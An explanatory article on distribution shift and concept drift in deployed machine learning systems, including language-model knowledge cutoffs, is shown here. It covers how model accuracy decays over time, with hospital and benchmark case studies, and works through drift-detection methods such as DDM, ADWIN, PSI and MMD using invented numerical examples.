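# How deployed AI systems detect and handle change over time: concept drift, seasons and knowledge cutoffs

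## What does it mean for the world to change after a model is trained?

Developers train a machine learning model on past cases whose outcomes they know, then use it to predict the outcomes of new cases. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. It tends to arise over a long deployment because diseases spread and laws and habits change, while the model stays as it was when its developers finished it.

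*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from about 134,000 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017. The model takes what the triage nurse records about an arriving patient (age, main complaint, urgency, time since the last visit) and estimates the probability that the hospital will admit that patient. Adding up the day's probabilities gives a forecast of admissions. The researchers ran the model, unchanged, on the records of 2018 to 2023. Its daily forecast was off by 7.42 beds on average, at a hospital that admitted about 62 patients a day, and the quarterly figure ranged from 0.47 to 13.1 beds. The model performed worst in early 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave.

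The patients had changed while the model stayed the same. Over the six years, their mean age rose by 1.7 years, they returned to the emergency department more often, and their mix of complaints was different. The model still ranked patients well. The chance that it gave an admitted patient a higher score than a discharged one averaged 0.875, compared with 0.860 in the training period. But its probabilities no longer added up to the number of beds needed.

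### Three ways for the data to change

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome. In the hospital, X is the triage record and Y is whether the patient gets a bed. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of record and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which patients arrive. P(Y|X) is the probability of admission for a patient with a given record, and it is what the model tries to estimate. The same joint distribution also equals P(Y) P(X|Y), where P(Y) is the overall share of patients admitted and P(X|Y) describes what admitted and discharged patients typically look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, sorts changes by the factor that moves:

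- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), in the strictest version while P(X) stays the same.

An invented hospital about the size of the Perth hospital illustrates the differences. On an ordinary day, 200 patients arrive, and triage staff record only whether each patient is short of breath. The model has learned the exact ordinary-day admission rates for patients with and without shortness of breath, and it applies those rates every day.

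| Day | Breathless arrivals (share admitted) | Other arrivals (share admitted) | Forecast | Beds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 (60%) | 150 (20%) | 60 | 60 |
| Covariate shift | 80 (60%) | 120 (20%) | 72 | 72 |
| Label shift | 80 (75%) | 180 (33%) | 84 | 120 |
| Concept drift | 50 (40%) | 150 (20%) | 60 | 50 |

The covariate shift happens when a nearby lung clinic closes and more breathless patients come to the hospital. They are no sicker than breathless patients were before, so the forecast rises with their number and stays correct. Covariate shift can also make a model less accurate. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during COVID-19, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) point out that the new inputs may be mostly of a kind the model handles poorly, for instance because it was trained on few such patients.

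In the label shift example, an influenza outbreak doubles the number of patients who need a bed, from 60 to 120, while the number who do not stays at 140. As before, half of the patients who need a bed are breathless, and so are one in seven of the others. The forecast rises, but not by enough. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe the same pattern in a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model's estimate is 5%, and they suspect that the true rate is higher, because a model fitted to a rare disease will underestimate it in doubtful cases.

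Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, by Bayes' rule. Here, a breathless patient's chance of admission rises from 60% to 75%. Knowing the new P(Y) is enough to correct for this change. If a share p of arrivals needs a bed, the breathless share should be p/2 + (1 − p)/7. On the outbreak day, 80 of 260 arrivals are breathless, so p is about 0.46, which is 120 beds. Lipton and colleagues generalise this calculation, which needs no new outcome data, to any classifier whose pattern of errors is known and differs enough between classes.

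In the concept drift row, the hospital has started sending some breathless patients home with a monitor. The same people arrive with the same complaints, so no one can detect the change from the inputs. The model overestimates the number of beds needed by ten every day until someone compares its forecasts with the outcomes.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, note that the three kinds of change often occur together. Researchers also use the terms differently. Holzinger and Colletti use "concept drift" in the narrow sense, for a change in P(Y|X). Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use it in a broad sense, for any change in P(X,Y) over time, and report that a growing number of publications do the same. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) restates the broad sense as statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. Williams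 and colleagues apply the term more loosely, to the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, reviewed the competing names and found "concept shift" used both for a change in P(Y|X) and for any sudden change. Below, "concept drift" has the narrow sense unless a cited work means the broad one.

### Speed, recurrence and the calendar

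Changes also differ in how they unfold. A sudden change replaces one state with another, as when a new admission policy takes effect on a Monday. An incremental change passes through many intermediate states, as when a city's population slowly ages. In a gradual change, the old and new states alternate and the new one becomes more frequent. For example, some doctors adopt a guideline at once and others months later, so for a while a patient's chance of a bed depends on who is on duty. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns after an absence. The boundaries between these types are also matters of convention. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call a change gradual if it moves only a small distance in any short period, and call the alternating kind probabilistic drift.

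Seasonal shift is recurring change tied to the calendar, such as winter illness. It differs from a one-off anomaly, such as a bus crash that fills the emergency department for one night. Bayram and colleagues cite a proposal that a new state must last for at least two time points to count as drift, which excludes momentary disturbances. Webb and colleagues describe an intermediate case called a blip, a short run of data that follows a consistent pattern. Their example is Cyber Monday, the one-day online sale after Thanksgiving. A model that adapts to a blip may lose accuracy when the old state returns. On the first evening, a bus crash and the start of an influenza season can look alike in the bed count. The calendar helps identify influenza, but only roughly, because winter illnesses vary in when they start and how long they last.

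Researchers disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change and says of hotter summers and cooler winters that "this is not drift, just part of the concept." *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) classifies a weather model's move from autumn to winter data as covariate shift, but holiday spending in a fraud model as a change in P(Y|X). Much of the disagreement disappears once the model's inputs are specified.

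Suppose the influenza outbreak returns every winter and, for simplicity, lasts half the year. A model trained on a full year of records that omit the date can only learn the average of the two seasons. It gives a breathless patient a 69% chance of admission and any other patient 27%, so it forecasts 76 beds on a summer day, when the hospital needs 60, and 104 on a winter day, when it needs 120. The errors cancel over the year, but the forecast is wrong every day. The arrival of winter is concept drift for this model because the same triage record now goes with a different chance of admission.

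Now add the season, S, to the inputs. The model can learn P(Y|X,S), with one pair of rates for summer and another for winter, and its forecast is right in both. These rates do not change from year to year. What changes when winter comes is the value of S, an input, and so the seasonal change has become ordinary covariate shift. The two descriptions are linked by

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,S) P(S|X)

where the sum runs over the seasons. The first term on the right is constant and the weights move with the calendar, so the left side moves as well. Adding the date is no cure for a model whose training data contained no winter, or for a winter unlike earlier ones. How to build a seasonal baseline is a separate problem.

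The argument applies to any influence that the inputs leave out. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes and nobody records severity, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes even though the treatment works as well as before. An older name for such an unrecorded influence is hidden context. Developers can sometimes add it to the inputs. Forecasts of patient arrivals have long used the day of the week, the month and public holidays, but these don't capture lockdowns. In *Forecasting patient flows with pandemic induced concept drift using explainable machine learning*, Susnjak and Maddigan (2023) therefore gave their models the official COVID-19 alert level, Google search terms and pedestrian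 counts, and found these inputs effective. Monitoring can also take context into account. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) describes a test that flags only the changes that a context such as time or weather doesn't explain.

### Language models and the date

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. This training data contains little or no text from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, but people go on using the model for months or years beyond it. The model has no clock, so it usually gets today's date from the system prompt, which is text that the service's operator places before the user's first message. Many services also use search-augmented models, which retrieve documents while answering. The documents provide newer information as input, but the model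 itself doesn't change.

Three distinct things can go wrong. For example, a nurse at the hospital might use a language model in December 2026 that has a knowledge cutoff of June 2025.

A model with no date in its input may assume the wrong year. If a nurse asks the age of a patient born in September 1960, the model may calculate from 2025 and answer 64 when the right answer is 66. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models trained to follow instructions what year it was. The answers fell within a year of the end of the data used in that last stage of training. Naming a year in the system prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, so the problem is easy to fix for simple date questions.

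Facts a model learned in training can become outdated. The hospital replaced its sepsis protocol in the spring of 2026, but the model still gives the old one. This can happen even when the system prompt gives the correct date. It is concept drift, because the same question now has a different right answer. The correct date was enough to fix the admissions forecast because the training data included earlier winters. But text from before June 2025 can't contain a protocol written in 2026, so the model needs search or new training.

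A model can fail to account for time that passes during a conversation. Suppose a nurse asks on Monday how many beds are free, and the model looks it up and correctly reports twelve. On Thursday the nurse returns to the same conversation and asks whether the ward can take four more patients. The model answers yes based on Monday's count. The date and the bed count were both correct when they entered the conversation. To fix this, a system would have to timestamp each new message and get the model to look up the information again when the gap is long enough to matter.

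### Finding out, and deciding what to do

Operators can measure a model's errors only once they know the true outcomes. Label delay is the time between a prediction and its outcome becoming known. It is about a day for the bed forecast. For a model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days, it is a month, so a change on 1 June cannot fully show in the error rate before July. *Concept drift*, an overview by the engineers' association IEEE, describes label delay as the main practical obstacle for methods that track a model's errors. Methods that track only the inputs avoid the delay, but they would miss the hospital's new home-monitoring policy because it doesn't change the arrivals. A chatbot's operator may never learn the outcome, because a nurse who follows an outdated protocol has no particular reason to report back.

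Lu and colleagues separate detection, which establishes whether the data has changed, from understanding, which establishes when, how and where it changed, and from adaptation, which is the response. Understanding is easy to skip, but mistakes in it matter because different causes can set off the same alarm. Suppose the hospital tracks how often its model is right when it predicts a bed for every breathless patient and none for anyone else. The model is right 75% of the time on an ordinary day and 69% of the time during the influenza outbreak, although it still picks out the same fraction of patients who need a bed and the same fraction of those who don't. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy depends on the balance of outcomes, so a detector that monitors accuracy can raise an alarm when only that balance has changed.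 Accuracy may also fall because the task itself has become harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, check for this by comparing the old model with one trained on the new period. If the new model does no better, the old model's age did not cause the drop.

The right response depends on which kind of change has occurred. Concept drift requires data on new outcomes and usually retraining, and staff may override the forecast by hand while those data come in. For the influenza outbreak, correcting the admission rate is enough, as in the calculation that recovered 120 beds from the share of breathless arrivals. The closure of the lung clinic requires no change to the model. If a hospital mistook the clinic's patients for an outbreak and applied the outbreak correction, it would prepare 144 beds when it needed 72.

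## How quickly do models lose accuracy as their training data ages?

The rate varies from model to model. Among models trained on American school portraits up to 1944, some lost 8 percentage points of accuracy on later portraits and others lost 25. Some hospital models stay about as accurate for two years, while others work well for a year and then fail abruptly. Part of this variation comes from how researchers test for ageing.

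### Testing on later data

Developers test a model on records kept out of its training, often chosen at random. If the records run from 2016 to 2020, the model may train on the first and third weeks of March 2019 and be tested on the second. No deployed model has that advantage, because its training data ends before it is put to use. Developers can reproduce this situation by splitting the records by date, training the model on the earlier ones and testing it on the later ones.

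The choice of test data can change which model looks best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares six models that predict how much fuel a Canadian Coast Guard ship burns. Models built from many decision trees beat linear models under a random split, but the linear models did better when the test set was the latest fifth of the records. The tree models had closely fitted the conditions in the training records and did much worse on new ones. Later data is not always harder to predict, since one linear model's typical error fell from 77 to 65 litres an hour.

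Testing on a single split by date can also mislead, because the result can depend on the start date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests three models that predict clicks on advertisements. It scores them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a click) above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one start date, all three models scored about 0.014 higher on a random split than on the next day's data. With another start date, the two scores differed by less than 0.001.

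### The temporal drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti therefore test many start dates and arrange the results in a temporal drift matrix. They divide the data into periods, and the entry M(i,j) is how well a model trained on all data up to and including period i performs on period j.

Suppose the invented hospital's home-monitoring scheme spreads over three years. Of the 50 breathless patients who arrive each day, the hospital admits 60% in year 1, 50% in year 2 and 40% in year 3. It continues to admit 20% of the other 150 patients. At the end of each year, developers train a new model on all the records so far, which learns the average admission rates. The table entries are each model's errors in beds per day.

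| Model trained up to | Year 1 (60 beds needed) | Year 2 (55 needed) | Year 3 (50 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (forecast 60) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Year 2 (forecast 57.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Year 3 (forecast 55) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each row shows one model's errors in successive years, and each column compares models of different ages on the same days. The diagonal, where i = j, gives each model's error in the last year of its training data, which averages 2.5 beds. The three entries to the right of the diagonal are errors in later years and average 7.5 beds. Holzinger and Colletti call the difference between these two averages decay, and here it is 5 beds.

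Randomly splitting all three years into training and test data would hide most of this. The model would forecast 55 beds every day, and its test error would average 3.3 beds. If the hospital admits only 30% of breathless patients in year 4, it will need 45 beds, and the error will be 10 beds.

Iovine and colleagues compare old and new models by dividing the old model's accuracy by the new one's. Their "stability horizon" is the number of periods for which this ratio stays above a chosen level. On satellite images of land use, the ratio stayed at or above 60% for an average of 5.1 years when models were updated year by year. The 60% threshold is lenient, but several models were still above it in the sixth year, the last one tested.

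### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

Holzinger and Colletti filled in drift matrices for three tasks. The first is to identify the sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The second is to predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. The third is to use titles and abstracts to sort papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2000 and 2025 into seven subject areas.

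For the portraits, the researchers compared models with more or fewer built-in assumptions about images. A multilayer perceptron treats a picture as a list of pixels. Convolutional networks, and a deeper variant called residual networks, detect small local patterns wherever they occur. Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and learn how these relate. The researchers trained all of these on the portraits alone. They also took nine encoders that others had pretrained on large general image collections, froze them, and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

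The table gives averages over all training cutoffs for four of the 21 models.

| Model | Accuracy in own period | Accuracy in later years | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 13.7 |
| Frozen ConvNeXt encoder | 80% | 71% | 9.2 |
| Frozen DINOv3 encoder | 66% | 58% | 7.9 |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69% | 62% | 7.1 |

Convolutional and residual networks were the most accurate in their own period but lost the most accuracy afterwards, between 12 and 14 points, compared with 8 to 10 for the frozen encoders. Holzinger and Colletti explain this by arguing that the features that best separate the sexes in one era are often tied to that era's hairstyles, clothing and photography. Maps of which pixels most affect the output are consistent with this explanation. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the convolutional network's sensitivity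 narrowed to two spots at the eyes, while the perceptron's stayed spread over the whole frame, including the background. The maps don't establish the cause, though, and the researchers call their analysis descriptive.

The Amazon results were similar. All the models trained for this task started from word representations from RoBERTa, an existing language model. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had some of the lowest squared errors in their own period, at about 0.7, but the largest increases later, up to 0.128. The errors of models that average the words and ignore their order rose by 0.075 to 0.089. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, was the steadiest, with an increase of 0.043.

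The arXiv task did not follow this pattern. The trained models all began with an AUC of about 0.97 or 0.98 and lost about 0.03, whatever their design. The two largest losses, 0.065 and 0.073, came from frozen encoders, one of them DeBERTa-v3. Using RoBERTa may also have made ageing look milder than it is. RoBERTa came out in 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2000" was built on a language model that had already learned from much later text.

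A model that loses more accuracy can also remain the more accurate one. The convolutional network lost almost twice as much as the small perceptron, but on later portraits it was still 17 points more accurate, and 8 points ahead of the best frozen encoder. On later reviews, a small transformer had the lowest average error, although DeBERTa-v3 was steadier. The ranking did reverse for models trained only on the first half of 2014, where word-averaging models ended up ahead of recurrent ones, but by the 2017 cutoff the recurrent models led again. Holzinger and Colletti advise developers to consider how long a model will run between retrainings as well as its initial accuracy. Their figures support this advice, but not choosing a model only because it loses little accuracy.

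The frozen encoders' advantage on portraits also depends on the training cutoff. When the training data ended in 1944, average accuracy fell by 21 points for the frozen encoders and 17 for the convolutional networks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of design from that of size, which matters because the smallest convolutional and residual networks lost less accuracy than larger ones.

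### The earlier benchmark

Much of this work builds on *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark assembled from five datasets. Models are trained on data from the years before a fixed date and tested on data from the years after it. With standard training, accuracy fell from 98% to 80% on school portraits, from 79% to 70% on news categories, and from 58% to 54% on land use. AUC for predicting deaths in hospital fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the standard training results across the six tasks show an average drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. *Wild-Time* also tested a dozen other training methods, many designed to withstand changing data, and none was consistently better than standard training.

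To check whether the later data was simply harder, Yao and colleagues trained a second model on data from all periods and tested it on the same later years. The second model did much better on most tasks, so the age of the first model's data mattered. They report a large gap on every task, but their table shows an exception. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 15 days, the model trained on all periods scored 57%, while the model trained only on the past scored 61%. The fall from 73% to 61% on that task may therefore have little to do with ageing.

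Wild-Time's creators chose datasets in which performance dropped, so the benchmark can't show how common decay is. They left out a rainfall task on which a model trained on earlier months scored 46% and one trained on all months scored 48%.

### Do 91% of models degrade?

The widely repeated statistic that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets, for a total of 128 combinations, and reported "temporal model degradation in 91% of cases."

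The researchers tested the 128 on historical data, not in live systems, by running 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it some days, months or years after that date. They divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 means no change and 2 means the error has doubled. They kept only combinations that began with good predictions, and only datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome.

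The paper gives no threshold for counting a combination as degraded, so the 91% may include both models whose error rose slightly and models whose error rose sharply. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the models degraded. The sample is narrow. Of the 32 datasets, 26 are flight delays at American airports or share prices, and the rest are hospital waiting times and the weather in Basel. The models predicted numbers that vary from day to day, and nobody retrained them. The study is good evidence that forecasting models often get worse without retraining, even when the outcome looks stable, but it doesn't estimate the share of deployed AI systems that fail.

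Vela and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data. The expected error of an unchanged model depends only on the joint distribution P(X,Y) of the cases it receives, so if the error rises and stays high, that distribution has changed, even if a plot of the outcome looks stable. The study's results do support the narrower claim that the same change can ruin one model's accuracy and barely affect another's.

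### Evidence from hospitals

Evidence from deployed systems is scarcer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds in that time.

The study uses AUC to measure how well a system ranks patients by risk. It also checks calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a system gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. The calibration slope, one summary of this, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. Each cell gives the value before deployment, in the first six months, and after that.

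| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis systems, the calibration slope had clearly dropped within six months, when AUC had hardly changed. The Perth admissions model also kept ranking patients well while its bed forecasts became inaccurate. Staff who tracked only AUC would have noticed these problems late. Hospitals act on fixed risk thresholds, so miscalibration changes how many patients trigger an alert.

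Calibration worsened most when more of a system's inputs were missing at prediction time, for instance when laboratory results arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with the decline. These are correlations in four systems, and Kopanitsa does not claim to have isolated causes. In real use, unlike in simulations, staff may respond to a warning and prevent the crisis, and the records then show a patient who was given a high risk and stayed well. Some of the apparent overestimation could therefore come from successful interventions.

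A change in record-keeping can also produce a sharp break in accuracy. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, from the public database MIMIC-IV. They trained a separate model on each year to predict deaths in hospital and tested it on every year. The years fell into two blocks, and models trained in either block did well on years from that block and worse on years from the other. The boundary falls around the time when American hospitals replaced the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes with ICD-10. The share of patients who died stayed stable.

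Fernández-Narro and colleagues found nearly the same boundary by grouping years whose data looked alike, and they propose this as an early indicator of trouble. The check is promising because it needs no model and little outcome data, but it was tested retrospectively on one large break in twelve yearly data points. The database also disguises dates, so a record's assigned year can be off by one, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make the break look sharper than it was.

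Their result is also relevant to Wild-Time, whose task of predicting deaths uses the same database and splits training from test data at the end of 2013. Some of the fall in AUC from 0.91 to 0.73 may come from the new codes rather than from the gradual shifts that Yao and colleagues describe in their benchmark.

### Why decay is uneven

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital to fail suddenly. The hospital switched off the alert, made by the medical software company Epic Systems, in April 2020 because it was flagging patients spuriously. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many feverish patients now had COVID-19 instead. This was concept drift, and no model trained before 2020 could have learned the new relationship.

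Other abrupt failures have no such visible trigger. In one of the simulations by Vela and colleagues, a neural network predicted well for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. A change harms a model only if it affects something the model relies on. It can also build up unnoticed until the inputs leave the range of the training data, where two models that used to make similar predictions can make very different ones. The same reasoning explains why some systems hold steady. The outpatient diagnosis system lost only 0.02 of AUC, and its inputs went missing less often than those of the ward and sepsis systems.

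Accuracy can also rise after training ends. For portrait models trained up to 1978, every model family in Holzinger and Colletti's comparison was more accurate on later portraits than on those of 1978, by 1 to 6 points on average. The best convolutional network rose from 86% to 91%. The models had not improved, but portraits from the late 1970s were probably harder to sort by sex than later ones.

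Some models lose accuracy and recover it on a yearly cycle. Vela and colleagues found errors that rose and fell over 365 days, even in predictions of flight delays and hospital waits, which showed no obvious seasonal pattern themselves. A weather model trained on three months of data had a stronger error cycle, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. Such a model can fail in summer and work again the next winter without being changed. Other errors persist or grow. Google Flu Trends, for example, estimated influenza levels well from web searches in 2008 but predicted twice the true level in 2013.

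## How do drift detectors work?

A drift detector compares recent data or errors with a reference and raises an alarm when they differ enough. The simplest detectors count a model's mistakes, so they have to wait for the true outcomes. Others compare the model's inputs, which are available immediately but can change without making the model less accurate. Some newer methods try to estimate accuracy before outcomes arrive, and others try to keep false alarms rare no matter how often an operator checks.

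### Tracking errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which treats a model's error rate the way a factory treats its rate of defective products. Suppose a classifier has handled n cases and got a share p of them wrong. If the true error rate is constant, p varies by chance with a standard deviation of

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

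DDM updates p and s after every outcome and stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. After an alarm, the system trains a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls again before it reaches the alarm level, the system treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

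Suppose a model has been wrong on 100 of its first 1,000 cases, and p + s has just reached its lowest value. Here s is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the alarm level is about 12.85%. If the error rate rises to 15%, p climbs slowly because it still averages over the first 1,000 cases. On average, p + s reaches the warning level after about 250 further cases and the alarm level after about 700. A hospital with 200 arrivals a day would get the alarm after about three and a half days, plus the time it takes for labels to arrive.

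The length of the model's history also affects detection. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. After 10,000 cases at 10%, the alarm level is only 10.9%, but the detector needs about 1,400 new cases to reach it because the old cases outweigh the new ones. After 100 cases at 10%, the alarm level is 19%, which a rise to 15% would normally never reach.

Gama and colleagues tried DDM on two and a half years of half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong. A tree trained only on the 3,836 most recent cases, which DDM had selected, got 10.4% wrong. A day has 48 half-hours, so the second tree made five mistakes and the first made nine. Over the last week, the error rate fell by less, from 23.5% to 19.9%.

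ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't average over the whole history. It keeps a window W of recent results, scored 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, and considers many ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the average error of the two parts differs by more than a threshold ε, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. The threshold is

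ε = √((1/2m) ln(4|W|/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here |W| is the number of cases in the window, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013) suggests a default of 0.2 for δ. The survey also defines m as the harmonic mean of n₀ and n₁. This is twice the value above, which makes the threshold about 30% too low for its statistical guarantee to hold.

The threshold is cautious because this guarantee applies to any independent data between 0 and 1. With 1,000 old cases and δ = 0.2, ε never falls below 7 percentage points, so ADWIN would normally miss the rise from 10% to 15%, however many new cases arrived. With 10,000 old cases, it would need about 3,300 new ones to detect the rise. Many implementations use a sharper threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors.

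The Page–Hinkley test adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance. Let x_t be 1 if the model gets case t wrong and 0 otherwise, and let x̄_t be the average so far. The test keeps a running total,

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ)

and raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than λ. In this test, δ is the size of change to ignore. While the error rate is stable, each case lowers the total by δ on average, so the total stays fairly close to its minimum. After the error rate rises, the total starts to climb. The software library CapyMOA sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default. With those values, a rise from 10% to 15% adds at most 0.045 per case on average, and the alarm takes well over 1,000 cases. A lower λ brings the alarm forward but also makes false alarms more common.

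Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how much late outcomes slow a detector that needs them to recognise concept drift. The detector took 1,300 cases to detect the drift when outcomes arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. A steady overall error rate can also hide a change if a model gets worse for one group of patients and better for another.

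A higher error rate also doesn't show what caused it. Oda points out that systems that retrain after every such alarm in effect treat all of them as concept drift.

### Comparing inputs

The population stability index (PSI), long used in credit scoring, measures how far the distribution of one variable has moved. Analysts divide the variable's values into bins and compare the share of cases in each bin:

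PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i/e_i)

where e_i is the share of the reference window in bin i and a_i is the share of recent cases. The index is 0 if all the shares match. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, uses ten bins with equal numbers of reference cases and an alarm threshold of 0.2, which is the standard industry setting.

Triage staff at the invented hospital from the first section record only whether a patient is short of breath, so two bins are enough, with the ordinary day as the reference.

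| Day | Breathless share | Term for breathless | Term for others | PSI | Error in bed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariate shift (clinic closes) | 40% | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Label shift (influenza) | 31% | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 36 too few |
| Concept drift (home monitoring) | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 too many |

PSI is largest on the day the forecast is exactly right and close to zero on the day the hospital runs 36 beds short. The index is calculated only from the inputs, so it can't show how the model uses them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same criticism of statistical tests on single variables, which can signal a change when the model is working as well as before.

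Sampling noise also raises PSI. With ten bins, a large reference window and no real change, batches of n cases have an average PSI of about 9/n. For batches of 50 cases, that is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every value v, it takes the share of reference cases at or below v and the share of recent cases at or below v. The test statistic D is the largest gap between these two shares:

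D = max |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

With n cases in each window, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a false-alarm rate of α raises an alarm when D exceeds about √(−ln(α/2)/n). With a 5% rate and 200 cases, the threshold is 0.136. When the lung clinic closes, the breathless share rises from 25% to 40%, so D is 0.15 and the test raises an alarm, although PSI stays well below 0.2. PSI measures the size of a change against a fixed threshold, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold shrinks as the windows get larger. With 20,000 cases in each window, a gap of 1.4 percentage points is enough to raise an alarm, whether or not such a small change matters. Khan and Sadaoui describe a detector called KSWIN that applies the same test to a model's recent errors, with a slightly lower threshold.

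Tests on single variables miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose breathless patients used to be mostly young and are now mostly old, while the overall shares of breathless and old patients stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole cases. It uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are random reference cases and y and y′ are random recent cases, then

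MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

where E is the average over many pairs. If nothing has changed, cases from different windows are as similar as cases from the same window, and the result is 0. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the software pools all the cases, divides them at random into two groups, and recalculates MMD. It repeats this perhaps 100 times and raises an alarm if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

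The result depends on the kernel, which is usually exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). Its width σ sets how different two cases must be to count as dissimilar. When cases have many variables, a change in only one of them barely affects the distances. Singh found that MMD with default settings almost never detected a shift in age alone.

Another way to compare whole cases is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The developer labels each reference case "old" and each recent case "new", trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. If the classifier does no better than guessing, with an AUC near 0.5, it has found no difference. Singh uses a simple linear classifier and raises an alarm at an AUC of 0.6. On the day the lung clinic closes, even the best classifier would reach only 0.575, because many patients look the same before and after the closure.

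This test lets the developer inspect which variables the classifier relies on, but a linear classifier detects only some kinds of change. Oda warns against giving the classifier any variable that always increases with time, such as a record number. That variable would separate old cases from new ones perfectly even if nothing else had changed.

All four input methods need a suitable reference window, because comparing January's inputs with July's would raise an alarm every winter. None of them can detect the home-monitoring policy.

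### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

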